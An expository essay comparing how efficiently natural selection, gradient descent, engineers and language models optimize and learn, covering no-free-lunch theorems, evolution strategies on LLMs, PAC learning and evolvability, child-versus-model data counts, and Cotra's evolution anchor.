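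The sensible baseline for comparing two engineers who trained from the same books is the set of designs that obey the known law. A score for engineering as a whole can start from random settings, but then the effort counted has to include the research that produced the law. Natural selection needs the same treatment, because a new species starts with its ancestors' genome. Comparing an engineer who has a library with a lineage that starts from random DNA would be unfair.

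According to a summary of Yudkowsky's *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), optimization power can be divided by the amount of earlier optimization that went into the system, instead of by resources. For an engineer, the earlier optimization includes the law, an education and the evolution of the brain, and nobody has a figure for the total. Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he asked how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence and how much from the ability to accumulate knowledge.

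Knowledge can also make a very high score easy to reach. A commenter on *Economic definition of intelligence* compared two tasks, each with an output of 10 million bits. In the first, all neighbouring bits must match, so only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones. Success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the bits must form a music file that sounds good. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the rule at once and invents the short program without noticing the effort. For a blind searcher told only "pass" or "fail", the first task really would be harder. This is a good defence of bits as a measure of rarity, but it also means that someone who already knows the rule may get a high score with very little work.

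### Output as a production function

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008, argued that dividing output by the resources used makes little sense, even if the output is in bits. He suggested instead describing a system by its production function, which gives the output on a particular task for each combination of inputs.

Suppose one engineer with one computer can check 100 designs a day. Adding nine engineers who share that computer raises the total to 150, while giving the one engineer nine more computers raises it to 500. Output per engineer is then 100, 15 or 500 designs a day, although the engineers are equally able in all three cases, because it depends on what other resources they have. It also falls as a team grows. For research on algorithms, Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* attributes this to people being unable to share what they know quickly,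 which makes a large project hard to divide among many of them.

Hanson proposed using partial derivatives instead, which measure how much output rises when one input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Yudkowsky replied that this still divides output by resources, only in smaller amounts. But he gave up the simple ratio, because it gives the same score to a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion FLOP and one that gets 80 bits from two trillion, and he thought the second was probably better designed. He called dividing by total resources "handwaving", meant as a reminder to account for the resources used.

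Yudkowsky also doubted that economics could supply the missing unit. Division works for interchangeable things, such as tonnes of steel or hours of computing, but not for designs, because a second copy of a drawing adds almost nothing to the first. Economists compare unlike things by their market prices, but he pointed out that a price only reflects somebody's judgement of value. Prices are therefore unreliable when traders judge poorly, and they can't be used at all to measure the intelligence of a whole economy.

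Hanson's production function is the better description because it shows how output changes with each input, which a single ratio hides. But a production function applies to one task at a time, so it doesn't offer a common unit either. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one optimizer ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This leaves some pairs unranked, such as the people and AI agents in METR's speedrun comparison, where the leader changes with the budget.

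Yudkowsky wrote that if human engineers had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, their products would be far superior to biology. That is probably right, since engineers could use natural selection's method whenever theory failed them. But nobody can run the comparison, and even if it came out as he expected, it would rank engineers above natural selection without showing by how much.

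## Counting trials to reach a fixed target

Bits measure how improbable a result is, but not how much searching it took. To measure search efficiency, we fix a problem and a quality level, then count the evaluations an optimizer makes before one of its candidates reaches that level. On Dawkins's lock, for example, spinning all the wrong wheels at once is about six times as efficient as solving the wheels in order. The count needs no baseline distribution, but it applies only to one problem, and the ratio between two methods could be quite different on another.

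### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no optimizer beats any other on average over all possible problems. In their set-up there is a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores, and a problem f gives each candidate a score. An optimizer tests candidates one at a time, never repeats one, and learns nothing except their scores. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem as

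Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

where both sums run over all possible problems f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores that optimizer a gets in its first m evaluations, and c turns that list into a measure of performance, such as the best score so far. δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the problems on which an optimizer's performance is exactly k. The two counts are equal for any optimizers a and b, any m, any k and any measure c.

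With four candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible problems. An optimizer that tests two candidates finds a 1 on 12 of the 16, whichever two it picks, even if it uses the first score to choose the second. When all problems are equally likely, the scores of tested candidates carry no information about the rest. On the four problems with exactly one 1, every optimizer needs 2.5 tries on average to find it. Igel and Toussaint give the general formula for this average as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1), where |X| is the number of candidates and n is the number of winning ones. Wolpert and Macready point out that, over all problems, climbing is no better than descending for finding the highest point.

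Optimizers can differ in their average number of tries when some problems are more likely than others. If the only 1 is always among the first two candidates, an optimizer that tries those two first needs 1.5 tries on average, and one that starts with the other two needs 3.5. Igel and Toussaint explain that, for a class of equally likely problems, the theorem holds only if the class is "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives a problem in the class. Only 31 of the 65,535 classes that can be formed from the 16 problems above have this property.

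Closed classes are rare, but the problems people care about could still form one. Igel and Toussaint also show that a class is not closed if the scores of neighbouring candidates can differ only by some amount smaller than the full range, because some shuffle would put the best candidate next to the worst. Most practical problems have such a limit, since making a beam a millimetre thicker rarely turns the strongest design into the weakest. For problems whose candidates are real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no-free-lunch theorems do not hold outside a few extreme cases.

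So we can rank optimizers over a realistic class of problems, but we need experiments as well as the theorem to learn which one is best and by how much. In *NeuroEvoBench*, Lange, Tang and Tian tuned ten evolutionary optimizers on nine neural-network tasks, with networks of about 3,400 to 53,000 parameters, and found no clear winner. They also found that results on the field's standard small test problems did not predict results on networks. Natural selection, gradient descent and engineering work on problems that differ far more than these, so a ratio measured on one problem is weak evidence about the ratio on another.

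### What a slope is worth

The theorem covers only optimizers that get just a score from each trial, whereas gradient descent also gets the slope of the loss for every parameter. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate these slopes, runs the network forward to get the loss and then works backward through the same operations. Together the two passes take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. Someone who could see only the loss would have to nudge the parameters one at a time to estimate the slopes, which takes a billion and one forward passes for a network with a billion parameters.

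Methods that search with scores without estimating every slope also get slower as the number of parameters, d, grows. For example, the loss ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) is a round bowl with its lowest point at zero. The gradient points directly away from the bottom, so gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches the bottom in one step. A score-only method can pick a random direction, use the current loss and two new trials to find the lowest point along that line, and move there. On average, a random direction accounts for 1/d of the squared distance to the bottom, so each step lowers the loss by an average of 1/d of its current value. With 1,000 parameters, cutting the loss to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 4,600 steps.

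A round bowl is unusually easy for gradient descent, which needs many steps when a bowl is steep in some directions and shallow in others. For convex problems, which have a single valley, Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved that score-only methods usually need at most about d times as many steps as gradient methods, where d is the number of parameters. With a billion parameters, a slowdown of that size would make score-only methods useless.

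The penalty can be far smaller if many directions don't affect the loss. Suppose a network has a billion parameters, but its loss depends on only 100 combinations of them. Random steps in the other directions don't change the loss, so the penalty is about 100, the effective dimension of the problem. When the directions matter to different degrees, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) uses the effective rank, (tr Q)²/tr(Q²), where tr Q is the sum of the curvatures in all the principal directions and tr(Q²) is the sum of their squares. A loss with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in a hundred others has an effective rank of about 4.

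Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task, seems to have a low effective dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that common pretrained models could learn tasks about as well when training was confined to a small number of dimensions. The adapter of Morris and colleagues is a more extreme case, with only 13 parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites both results, along with evidence that a few directions account for most of the gain in reward. These results all concern models that were already pretrained, so they do not show that a score-only method could do the pretraining efficiently.

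### Mutation as noisy gradient descent

A process of mutation and selection can follow a gradient without calculating one. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a single network. Each mutation adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every parameter. If the loss does not rise, the network keeps the mutation, and otherwise it returns to its previous state. As σ shrinks, the parameters x follow

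dx/dt = −(σ/√(2π)) ∇U/|∇U| + noise

where U is the loss, ∇U is its gradient and t counts mutations. Apart from the noise, this is gradient descent with steps of fixed length. If the network sometimes keeps a harmful mutation, with probability e^(−βΔU) for a rise of ΔU in the loss, the result is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, again with noise. Over many independent runs the noise averages out, leaving the path that gradient descent takes.

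Whitelam and colleagues tested the proof on two small networks that learned a sine curve. The average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed gradient descent in the network with 90 parameters, and so did the average of 100 runs in the other, which had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The match got worse as the mutations got larger.

The two methods follow the same path but are not equally efficient. By the formula, a mutation step in the larger network moves it 0.4σ downhill on average and about 61σ in random directions. Mutation steps therefore have to be tiny, whereas gradient descent on the smaller network gave the same results when the experimenters made its steps ten times longer. Whitelam and colleagues also note that the result does not extend to interacting populations or to mutations that change a network's structure. It doesn't directly cover DNA either, because one base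 can't change partway into another.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved a similar result for evolution strategies (ES), which test many mutated copies of a model and combine them into one update. If each of a model's d parameters is changed randomly with standard deviation σ, the total change has a length of about σ√d. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as models grow, the average update approaches the gradient. The number of copies needed to get close to that average is a separate question, and until recently most researchers assumed it would be impractically high for a large language model.

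### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies with a population of only 30. At each step they made 30 copies of a model, added random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then moved the original model by a weighted average of the 30 noise patterns, with positive weights for copies that scored above the mean and negative weights for those below it. Earlier experimenters had used populations of 10,000 or more on models with at most a few million parameters.

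The task was Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target by arithmetic on given numbers, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with PPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against a group of other answers to the same question. They gave every method the same number of training evaluations. They used the same settings for all the ES runs but tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by four of the seven models, using the better of two group sizes for GRPO.

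| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In most cases ES matched the final accuracy of reinforcement learning with less than 20% of the evaluations. This does not mean that scores are better than slopes, because reinforcement learning also depends on scores. It uses backpropagation, but has to estimate the slope of the reward from a sample of answers, each with a single score. Qiu and colleagues suggest that its estimates are noisier because it makes a random choice at every token, while ES changes each copy randomly once and adds no randomness when the copy answers. Their accuracy results come from one arithmetic game. On Qwen models, Sarkar and colleagues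 found ES and GRPO about equally good.

Dailey and colleagues explain how 30 trials can improve a model with 7 billion parameters. In their analysis, an update moves the model a distance α along the gradient and about α√(d/N) sideways, where α is the step size, d is the number of parameters and N is the population, or number of trials per update. Here the sideways movement is about 15,000 times as long as the movement along the gradient. A larger population reduces the sideways movement but doesn't increase the movement along the gradient, so extra trials stop helping once the sideways movement does little damage. On a small Sudoku task, they stopped helping at a population of about 30, because random changes of this size hardly affect a pretrained model.

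The experimenters also found that for most of a training run, all 30 copies did worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. Counting improved copies would therefore wrongly suggest that the process was not working. The copies differed in how much worse they were, and the weighted average used those differences. When the experimenters followed only the best of the 30, the model improved less. Smaller mutations produced some copies that beat the original, but progress was slower because random variation in the scores hid the differences between good and bad directions.

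*Hyper-ES* (2026) also starts from the premise that an update from a small population points almost entirely away from the useful direction, but it concludes that this drift makes training unstable. It therefore searches only a small space built from directions already known to lower the loss. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that the population needed depends largely on the reward and on how the method rescales it. Without the usual rescaling, a population of two was enough to improve capable models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, even with right-or-wrong rewards. The number of trials needed therefore depends partly on such details, and 30 is not a fixed requirement for language models.

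ES is much less efficient when there is no pretrained model to start from. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch, using simplified noise patterns that let them test up to 1,048,576 copies per update. With the same amount of text per step, the model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation. But the largest ES run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation, and a population of two did far worse. The ES model also had a different design that used only whole numbers, so the 180-fold difference doesn't isolate the effect of using gradients.

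The number of trials depends partly on how researchers implement the method. Sarkar and colleagues test each noise pattern twice, once added and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, developed a version that tests each pattern once. Given equal time, their version did better in 11 of 14 comparisons on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and was not significantly worse in any.

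### Searching for programs with a language model

Language models can also supply the mutations in program search. A model reads some of the best programs found so far and writes a changed version, which a computer runs and scores. Good versions join the pool for the next round. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) sampled millions of programs from its model, while thousands could be enough for its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025). AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications instead of 49. Later in 2025, Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve had found a record packing of 26 circles in a square after trying only about 150 programs.

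These systems worked on different problems, so the counts do not form a single trend, but they do show how much a good source of mutations can reduce the number of trials needed. Random edits to a program's text nearly always break it, whereas a model trained on a lot of human code usually produces code that runs. The count of 150 trials excludes that training, just as an engineer's count of prototypes excludes the work of discovering the laws the engineer relies on.

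### Peaks that evolution cannot reach

A count of trials is useful only if the search reaches the target. Natural selection does not always quickly reach even a local peak, a genotype that no single mutation would improve. Biologists often assume that it does, but Kaznatcheev (2019) proved in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* that on some fitness landscapes, the number of steps to a local peak grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes. If the path doubled in length with every two genes added, for instance, 100 genes would mean about 10¹⁵ steps.

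The cause is epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Some of Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes have only one peak and no pairs of mutations that are harmful separately but helpful together. On these landscapes, a population that fixes one beneficial mutation at a time always has a path to the peak, but the path can be impossibly long. On more rugged landscapes, no form of evolution, even one that sometimes accepts harmful mutations, can find even a local peak quickly in every case. This stronger result assumes the standard computer science conjecture that certain search problems have no fast general method.

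A landscape can be rugged without being hard. In Peck and Waxman's example, where every base affects the value of every other, the climb ended after about 17 mutations because low peaks were everywhere. Kaznatcheev's landscapes are hard because a population on them keeps finding small improvements. He shows that the advantage of the next mutation cannot shrink exponentially on these landscapes and has to follow a slower power law, like the one biologists have linked to apparently unlimited fitness gains in long-term experiments. How common such landscapes are in nature is an open question. Anyone counting generations should therefore use a fixed level of fitness as the target, such as 20% above the ancestor, rather than a peak the population may never reach.

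### What counts as one trial

Even within a single experiment, people can count trials in several ways. Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku run had 500 updates with 30 copies each, and every copy answered 800 problems. That is 500 trials if each update counts as one, 15,000 if each copy does, and 12 million if each answer does.

The choice can also decide which method looks more efficient. Sarkar and colleagues gave ES and GRPO the same hardware and time on Countdown, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% accuracy with ES and 23% with GRPO. But ES needs less memory, so it could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. If each update used one such batch, ES used about 630,000 trials, nearly eleven times GRPO's 59,000.

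The mismatch is much worse between natural selection, gradient descent and engineering. An organism's life may last 20 minutes for a bacterium or 60 years for an elephant. It tests thousands of genes together, and the number of offspring depends heavily on luck. A forward pass takes a fraction of a second and gives an exact loss for its batch. A prototype may take months, but an engineer who breaks a test beam also learns where it cracked and under what load. Counting each of these as one trial ignores how long it takes and how much information it provides.

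Engineers also do much of their searching between trials. Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, distinguish black-box problems, where the optimizer sees only scores, from problems whose formula it knows. In one example, the task is to find the x between −1 and 1 that maximizes 3x² + x, to within 0.001. Exhaustive search requires testing about 2,000 values. Someone who knows the formula can use calculus to narrow the candidates to the two endpoints and the point where the slope is zero, then test those three and choose x = 1.

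To include the reasoning, Alpcan and colleagues define a problem's difficulty as the smallest possible value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p). Here p is a program that finds the answer and proves it correct, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and t(p) is the number of steps it runs. Exhaustive search is a short program that runs for a long time, while a program that already contains the answer and its proof is longer but finishes quickly. This measure puts knowledge and search on one scale, but it requires a formula for the problem and the best program for solving it. Nobody has either for the design of a whole aircraft or the evolution of an eye.

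## Counting the data each learner needs

A single example can count for or against many candidates, while a trial tests only one. For instance, someone who learns that a lamp stayed dark with three switches on can discard every theory that predicted light. Sample complexity counts examples rather than trials, so it measures how much evidence a learner needs, regardless of how long the learner takes to process it.

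### Probably approximately correct

The standard definition comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. There is a hidden rule, and the learner sees random examples with their correct labels. The learner then has to produce a rule that is wrong on at most a share ε of new examples from the same source, and must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. If the hidden rule is one of a finite set H, any rule in H that fits all the examples will do once their number m satisfies

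m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

where |H| is the number of rules in the set. The proof takes a few lines. A rule with an error above ε fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m of them with probability less than e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule in the set survives is therefore below |H|e^(−εm), and the formula makes this at most δ.

Suppose a plant flowers only when certain conditions, such as warmth and moisture, all hold, and a botanist has 20 candidate conditions. Each is either required or irrelevant, so there are 2²⁰ possible rules. For an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives (13.9 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 370 examples. Doubling the number of possible rules adds only about 14 examples.

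The formula doesn't count computing time, and checking 2¹⁰⁰ rules one by one would take far too long. So the theory usually also requires the learner to be efficient, meaning that its data and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and of 1/ε.

### What natural selection can learn

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats natural selection as a restricted kind of PAC learner. The hidden rule f is an organism's ideal response to its conditions, for instance whether a cell should make a certain protein given which others are present. The genome encodes the actual response, r. Each experience adds one point if the two agree and subtracts one if they don't, so average performance is

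Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

where D(x) is how often the combination of conditions x occurs. Mutation produces a limited number of variants per generation. A variant that improves performance by at least some tolerance takes over, and if there is none, a variant that is about as good as the current one may do so. A class of rules is evolvable if this process reaches nearly perfect performance from any starting point, with efficient numbers of variants, experiences and generations.

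Selection in this model acts only on a variant's total score, so a low number of offspring doesn't show which of an organism's responses were wrong. A botanist, by contrast, can look at one plant that failed to flower and reject the rules it contradicts.

Valiant proves that rules like the botanist's are evolvable if every combination of conditions is equally common. Mutations add, remove or swap one condition at a time. Suppose the ideal response requires three conditions, and the organism starts by always responding, which is wrong in 7/8 of cases. Adding one irrelevant condition lowers the error to 1/2, so selection favours it, and later mutations swap it for a relevant one.

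An efficient process in this sense can still be very slow. The proof uses about 8(dn/ε)⁶ experiences to test each variant, where n is the number of conditions, d is a constant and 1 − ε is the required performance. With 20 conditions, a 5% error and d = 1, that is 5 × 10¹⁴ experiences, compared with 370 examples for the PAC learner. Any fixed power would have been enough for the proof, so real selection might need far fewer experiences, but the theory gives no estimate.

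In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved that a class is evolvable exactly when a learner can efficiently learn it from correlational queries, a narrower form of the statistical queries in Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. In a statistical query, the learner asks what share of all examples has some property and gets an approximate answer, but it can't look at single examples. In a correlational query, the learner proposes a rule and finds out only how well its outputs match those of the hidden rule on average.

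One direction of the theorem is easy to prove, because measuring a variant's performance amounts to making such a query. To prove the other, Feldman constructed genomes and mutations that simulate any given learner of this kind. The theorem therefore describes what some conceivable biology could evolve, and DNA-based life may be able to evolve much less.

No learner of this kind can learn parity rules. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of the switches in a hidden set are on. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all settings. If the hidden set has 50 switches, a guess that includes 49 of them and no others predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss, so selection has no partial success to act on.

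Choosing queries more cleverly doesn't help much. For any query, the squares of its correlations with all the parity rules add up to at most 1. If the answers are accurate to within 0.01, an answer of "about zero" eliminates at most 10,000 of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ rules, so finding the right one could take about 10²⁶ queries. A learner who sees individual examples needs only a few more than 100, because each example gives an equation about which switches matter, and ordinary algebra can find the answer from 100 independent equations.

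The PAC formula gives the same number of examples for parity rules as for the botanist's rules, because there are 2ⁿ rules of each kind. The two cases differ only in the kind of feedback the learner gets.

Valiant accepts that large parity rules look biologically unnatural, and regards this as what the theory predicts. A population can find rules that depend on only two switches, because 100 switches form just 4,950 pairs, few enough to try them all. Natural selection has also produced people who can do the algebra, so the limit applies to what selection can encode directly in genes, and organisms may be able to learn the rest.

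### Where gradient descent fits

Gradient descent averages its slopes over a batch of examples. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved that whether this limits it to statistical queries too depends on the batch size, b, and the precision, ρ, to which the computer rounds each slope. They keep every slope between −1 and 1, so a ρ of 0.001 means rounding to the nearest thousandth or so.

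Stochastic gradient descent can always learn whatever a statistical-query learner can. Whether it can learn more depends on its batch size b and precision ρ. If ρ is less than 1/(8b), it can also match any PAC learner. If bρ² is large compared with the logarithm of the problem's size, it can learn only what a statistical-query learner can. When ρ is 0.001, the first condition holds for batches of up to 124 examples, and the second holds only for batches well above a million. The theorems don't settle what happens between those sizes.

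Precision matters because the average of b yes-or-no answers is always a whole number divided by b. Coarse rounding hides the contribution of any single example, but with fine enough rounding the learner can recover the exact number of yes answers. It can then count the examples in a batch that begin with a certain pattern and lengthen the pattern until only one example fits, which reveals that example completely.

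Abbe and colleagues get this result by building a special network whose gradients carry the answers to such questions, so that training it in effect runs another learning algorithm. The theorem does not show that an ordinary network, such as a language model, would learn a large parity rule.

| Learner | What it learns from | Large parity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection in Valiant's model | The total score of each variant | Out of reach |
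| Gradient descent, very large batches and coarse rounding | Averages that hide single examples | Out of reach |
| Gradient descent, rounding fine enough for the batch | Averages that reveal single examples | Learnable with a specially built network |
| PAC learner | Single examples | Learnable |

Feldman and Valiant describe evolution as a constrained form of learning. The theorems rank natural selection at the bottom, the PAC learner at the top, and gradient descent at or above the level of statistical-query learners. This ranking only orders the processes by what they can learn at all, given one fixed target and any efficient budget. It doesn't show which needs less data on a particular task. On the Countdown arithmetic game, for example, evolution strategies needed fewer evaluations than reinforcement learning, even though they used only scores.

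### Words heard and tokens read

Measurements of how much data a learner needs are easiest to find for language. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) equates 10 million words with what a child encounters in the first two to five years, and 100 million with what a child encounters by age 12. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) says the average person has encountered about 350 million words by college age.

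Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares this with 100 million words for a 13-year-old and calls the gap three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures give a ratio of 150,000, which is more than five orders of magnitude. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the ratio in words is closer to 110,000. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives 10⁷ to 10⁸ words for young children and often 10¹² to 10¹³ for modern models, so the ratio could be anywhere from ten thousand to a million.

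These totals count different things. A child hears words while looking at the objects and people they refer to, whereas a text model gets only the words. The totals also depend on whether repeated words are counted. In BabyLM, a competition to train models on no more text than a child might encounter, a model can go through 100 million words ten times and process a billion in total. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) notes that the first two rounds of the competition set no limit on such repetition. The organizers reasoned that people also go back over language they remember.

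A more serious problem is that sample complexity requires a fixed target and accuracy. Llama 3 can write code and answer questions about medieval history, which no toddler can do. Meta used the 15 trillion tokens to produce all of Llama 3's abilities, and a model might match a child's grammar after a small fraction of that data.

Feng and colleagues made a closer comparison by training small models on transcripts of what children aged 6 to 36 months heard, recorded in 20 English-speaking families. One test asked a model to pick the grammatical sentence from each pair, so guessing would score 50%. Models with 124 million parameters averaged 55% when each was trained on one family's transcripts, which averaged about 142,000 tokens. Training on all the families' transcripts, 2.8 million tokens in total, raised the score to 67%. On a test of basic world knowledge, the models stayed at 50% in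 both cases.

Grammar improved with more data of this kind, but world knowledge did not. However, 2.8 million tokens is less than a third of even the lower estimate for a young child, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would do with a whole childhood's speech. Results also varied a good deal from family to family, for reasons beyond the amount of speech, so a word count alone can't predict how much a learner will get from its data.

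### The claim that evolution pretrained the child

People often object that the comparison leaves out most of the child's training, because natural selection had been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years before the child was born. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution, and childhood to the later stage when a pretrained model learns a new task from a few examples.

We can test this reply by asking how much of the ancestors' experience could have reached the child through genes. Suppose that people have been talking for 250,000 years, or 10,000 generations, and that each ancestor heard 350 million words. A single line of descent would have heard 3.5 trillion words, which is comparable to a language model's training data. But genes don't record those words, and selection changes genes only because some people have more surviving children than others.

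Hledík and colleagues put the limit for humans at 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could have added at most 6 million bits over the whole period, for all traits together, or about two millionths of a bit for each word heard. A model that receives 3 bits from each of 15 trillion tokens gets 45 trillion bits. Even the whole genome, which has room for at most 6.2 billion bits, could hold only about 2 billion tokens' worth at 3 bits per token. Evolution therefore can't have pretrained the child by passing on a compressed record of what its ancestors heard.

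However, a few bits can save a lot of data if they describe what kind of rule to look for. Suppose the botanist with 20 conditions had no idea what kind of rule governs flowering. Any assignment of "flowers" or "doesn't flower" to the 1,048,576 combinations would then be possible, and the botanist could learn nothing about unseen combinations from those already seen. To get the error down to 5%, the botanist would have to see about 90% of the combinations and guess the rest, which takes about 2.4 million random examples. Knowing that the plant needs certain conditions together, which can be stated in one sentence, cuts this to 370 examples.

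A genome could hold many instructions of this type, such as how to wire the brain, how strongly to adjust a connection after a surprise, and a tendency to attend to voices. *Human-like fleeting memory* reports a small example in machines, where language models learned better from child-sized datasets when their memory faded like a person's. So inherited structure may well explain much of a child's efficiency, even though the limit on the genome rules out inheriting a vocabulary or an encyclopedia, which make up much of what a model gets from pretraining. Evolution gave the child something closer to the network design and learning algorithm that engineers choose before training.

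Anyone who defends the comparison between children and models by counting evolution as part of the child's training must also count the ancestors' lives as part of the child's data. People then no longer look like efficient learners.

### From bits needed to steps needed

Counting bits can help predict how much data a learner will need. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) starts from the number of bits an agent has to learn about a chosen target, such as which action is best. If every step supplied the same number of bits about the target, the number of steps would be the bits needed divided by the bits per step.

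One test problem has 128 slot machines, of which only one pays out. Identifying it takes log₂ 128, or 7 bits, of information. Trying a single machine yields 0.066 bits at first, because the answer is almost certain to be no. Dividing 7 by 0.066 gives an estimate of 106 tries, but each failure makes the next try more informative, so the true average is about 64. The agent can also test half of the remaining machines at once, for a smaller payout. Each such test yields exactly 1 bit, so seven are enough.

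Lu and colleagues compared two agents on problems of this type. The first weighed the information from each action against the reward it gave up. It used the group tests, and its learning time grew only with the logarithm of the number of machines. The second used Thompson sampling, which picks a possible world at random according to the agent's current beliefs and takes the best action in that world. A group test is never the best action in any world, so this agent tried machines one at a time, and the gap between the two agents widened as the number of machines grew.

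For problems with noise, they replace simple division with a bound that includes what the information costs. Their information ratio, Γ, is the square of the expected reward given up in a step, divided by the bits gained. If Γ never exceeds some fixed value and the agent needs I bits to identify the best action, the average reward lost per step falls to ε or less within

T = IΓ/ε²

steps. With 128 machines that pay random amounts between 0 and 1, Γ for Thompson sampling is at most 44.4. Since I is at most 7 bits, an average loss of 0.1 takes no more than about 31,000 steps. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and an agent will often need far fewer.

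An agent can also need fewer bits if it settles for less than the best. In another of their examples, 5,000 machines have average payouts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Finding the best machine takes 12.3 bits, while finding the first one within 0.05 of the best takes about 5.7.

The same reasoning explains the result for parity. Identifying a rule for 100 switches takes 100 bits. A random example supplies nearly 1 bit until few possibilities remain, while a correlational query supplies almost nothing. Dividing the bits needed by the bits per example is much harder for language, because the number of bits needed depends on how many words, facts and shades of meaning count as knowing a language.

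### Data that engineers share

The PAC formula describes engineers poorly because it assumes random examples, while engineers choose their own. A botanist with a greenhouse could start with all 20 conditions present, remove one at a time and see whether the plant still flowers. Twenty experiments would identify the rule exactly, whereas 370 random observations would only make it likely that the error is small.

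It is also unclear who the learner is, because many projects share the same data. If a laboratory broke 200 steel samples and designers used the results for a thousand bridges, we could count 200 tests for the first bridge and none for the rest, or a fifth of a test for each. Neither figure measures how many examples an engineer needs to learn to build a bridge.

Language models have some of this advantage too, because a developer can train a model once and then run any number of copies, while every child has to learn from scratch. If we count each token as a word, Llama 3 was trained on about as many words as 150,000 thirteen-year-olds have heard combined. Its data efficiency relative to the children's therefore depends on how many separate learners one trained model replaces.

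Reusing data also weakens the guarantee in the PAC formula, which applies to a set of rules fixed before the examples arrive. But engineers often revise a formula after seeing where its predictions differ from old test results. The revised formula may fit every result in the handbook and still be wrong about the next beam, so they need new tests to check it.

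## Converting each optimizer into compute

What counts as a trial or an example can differ greatly between optimizers, but a FLOP is always a single arithmetic operation, so computation looks like a fairer unit. Developers already plan training runs in FLOP. Using the unit for natural selection requires deciding which events in the history of life count as arithmetic.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt at this conversion in a 2020 report. She wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, she treats computation as a key bottleneck and uses several facts about biology to guess how much computation such an AI would need.

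### The evolution anchor

One of those guesses, the evolution anchor, is an estimate of all the computation that animal nervous systems have done, from the first neurons to modern humans. If people's training methods are about as efficient as natural selection, Cotra reasoned, training the AI might take about this much. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation, which multiplies three rough figures:

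10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

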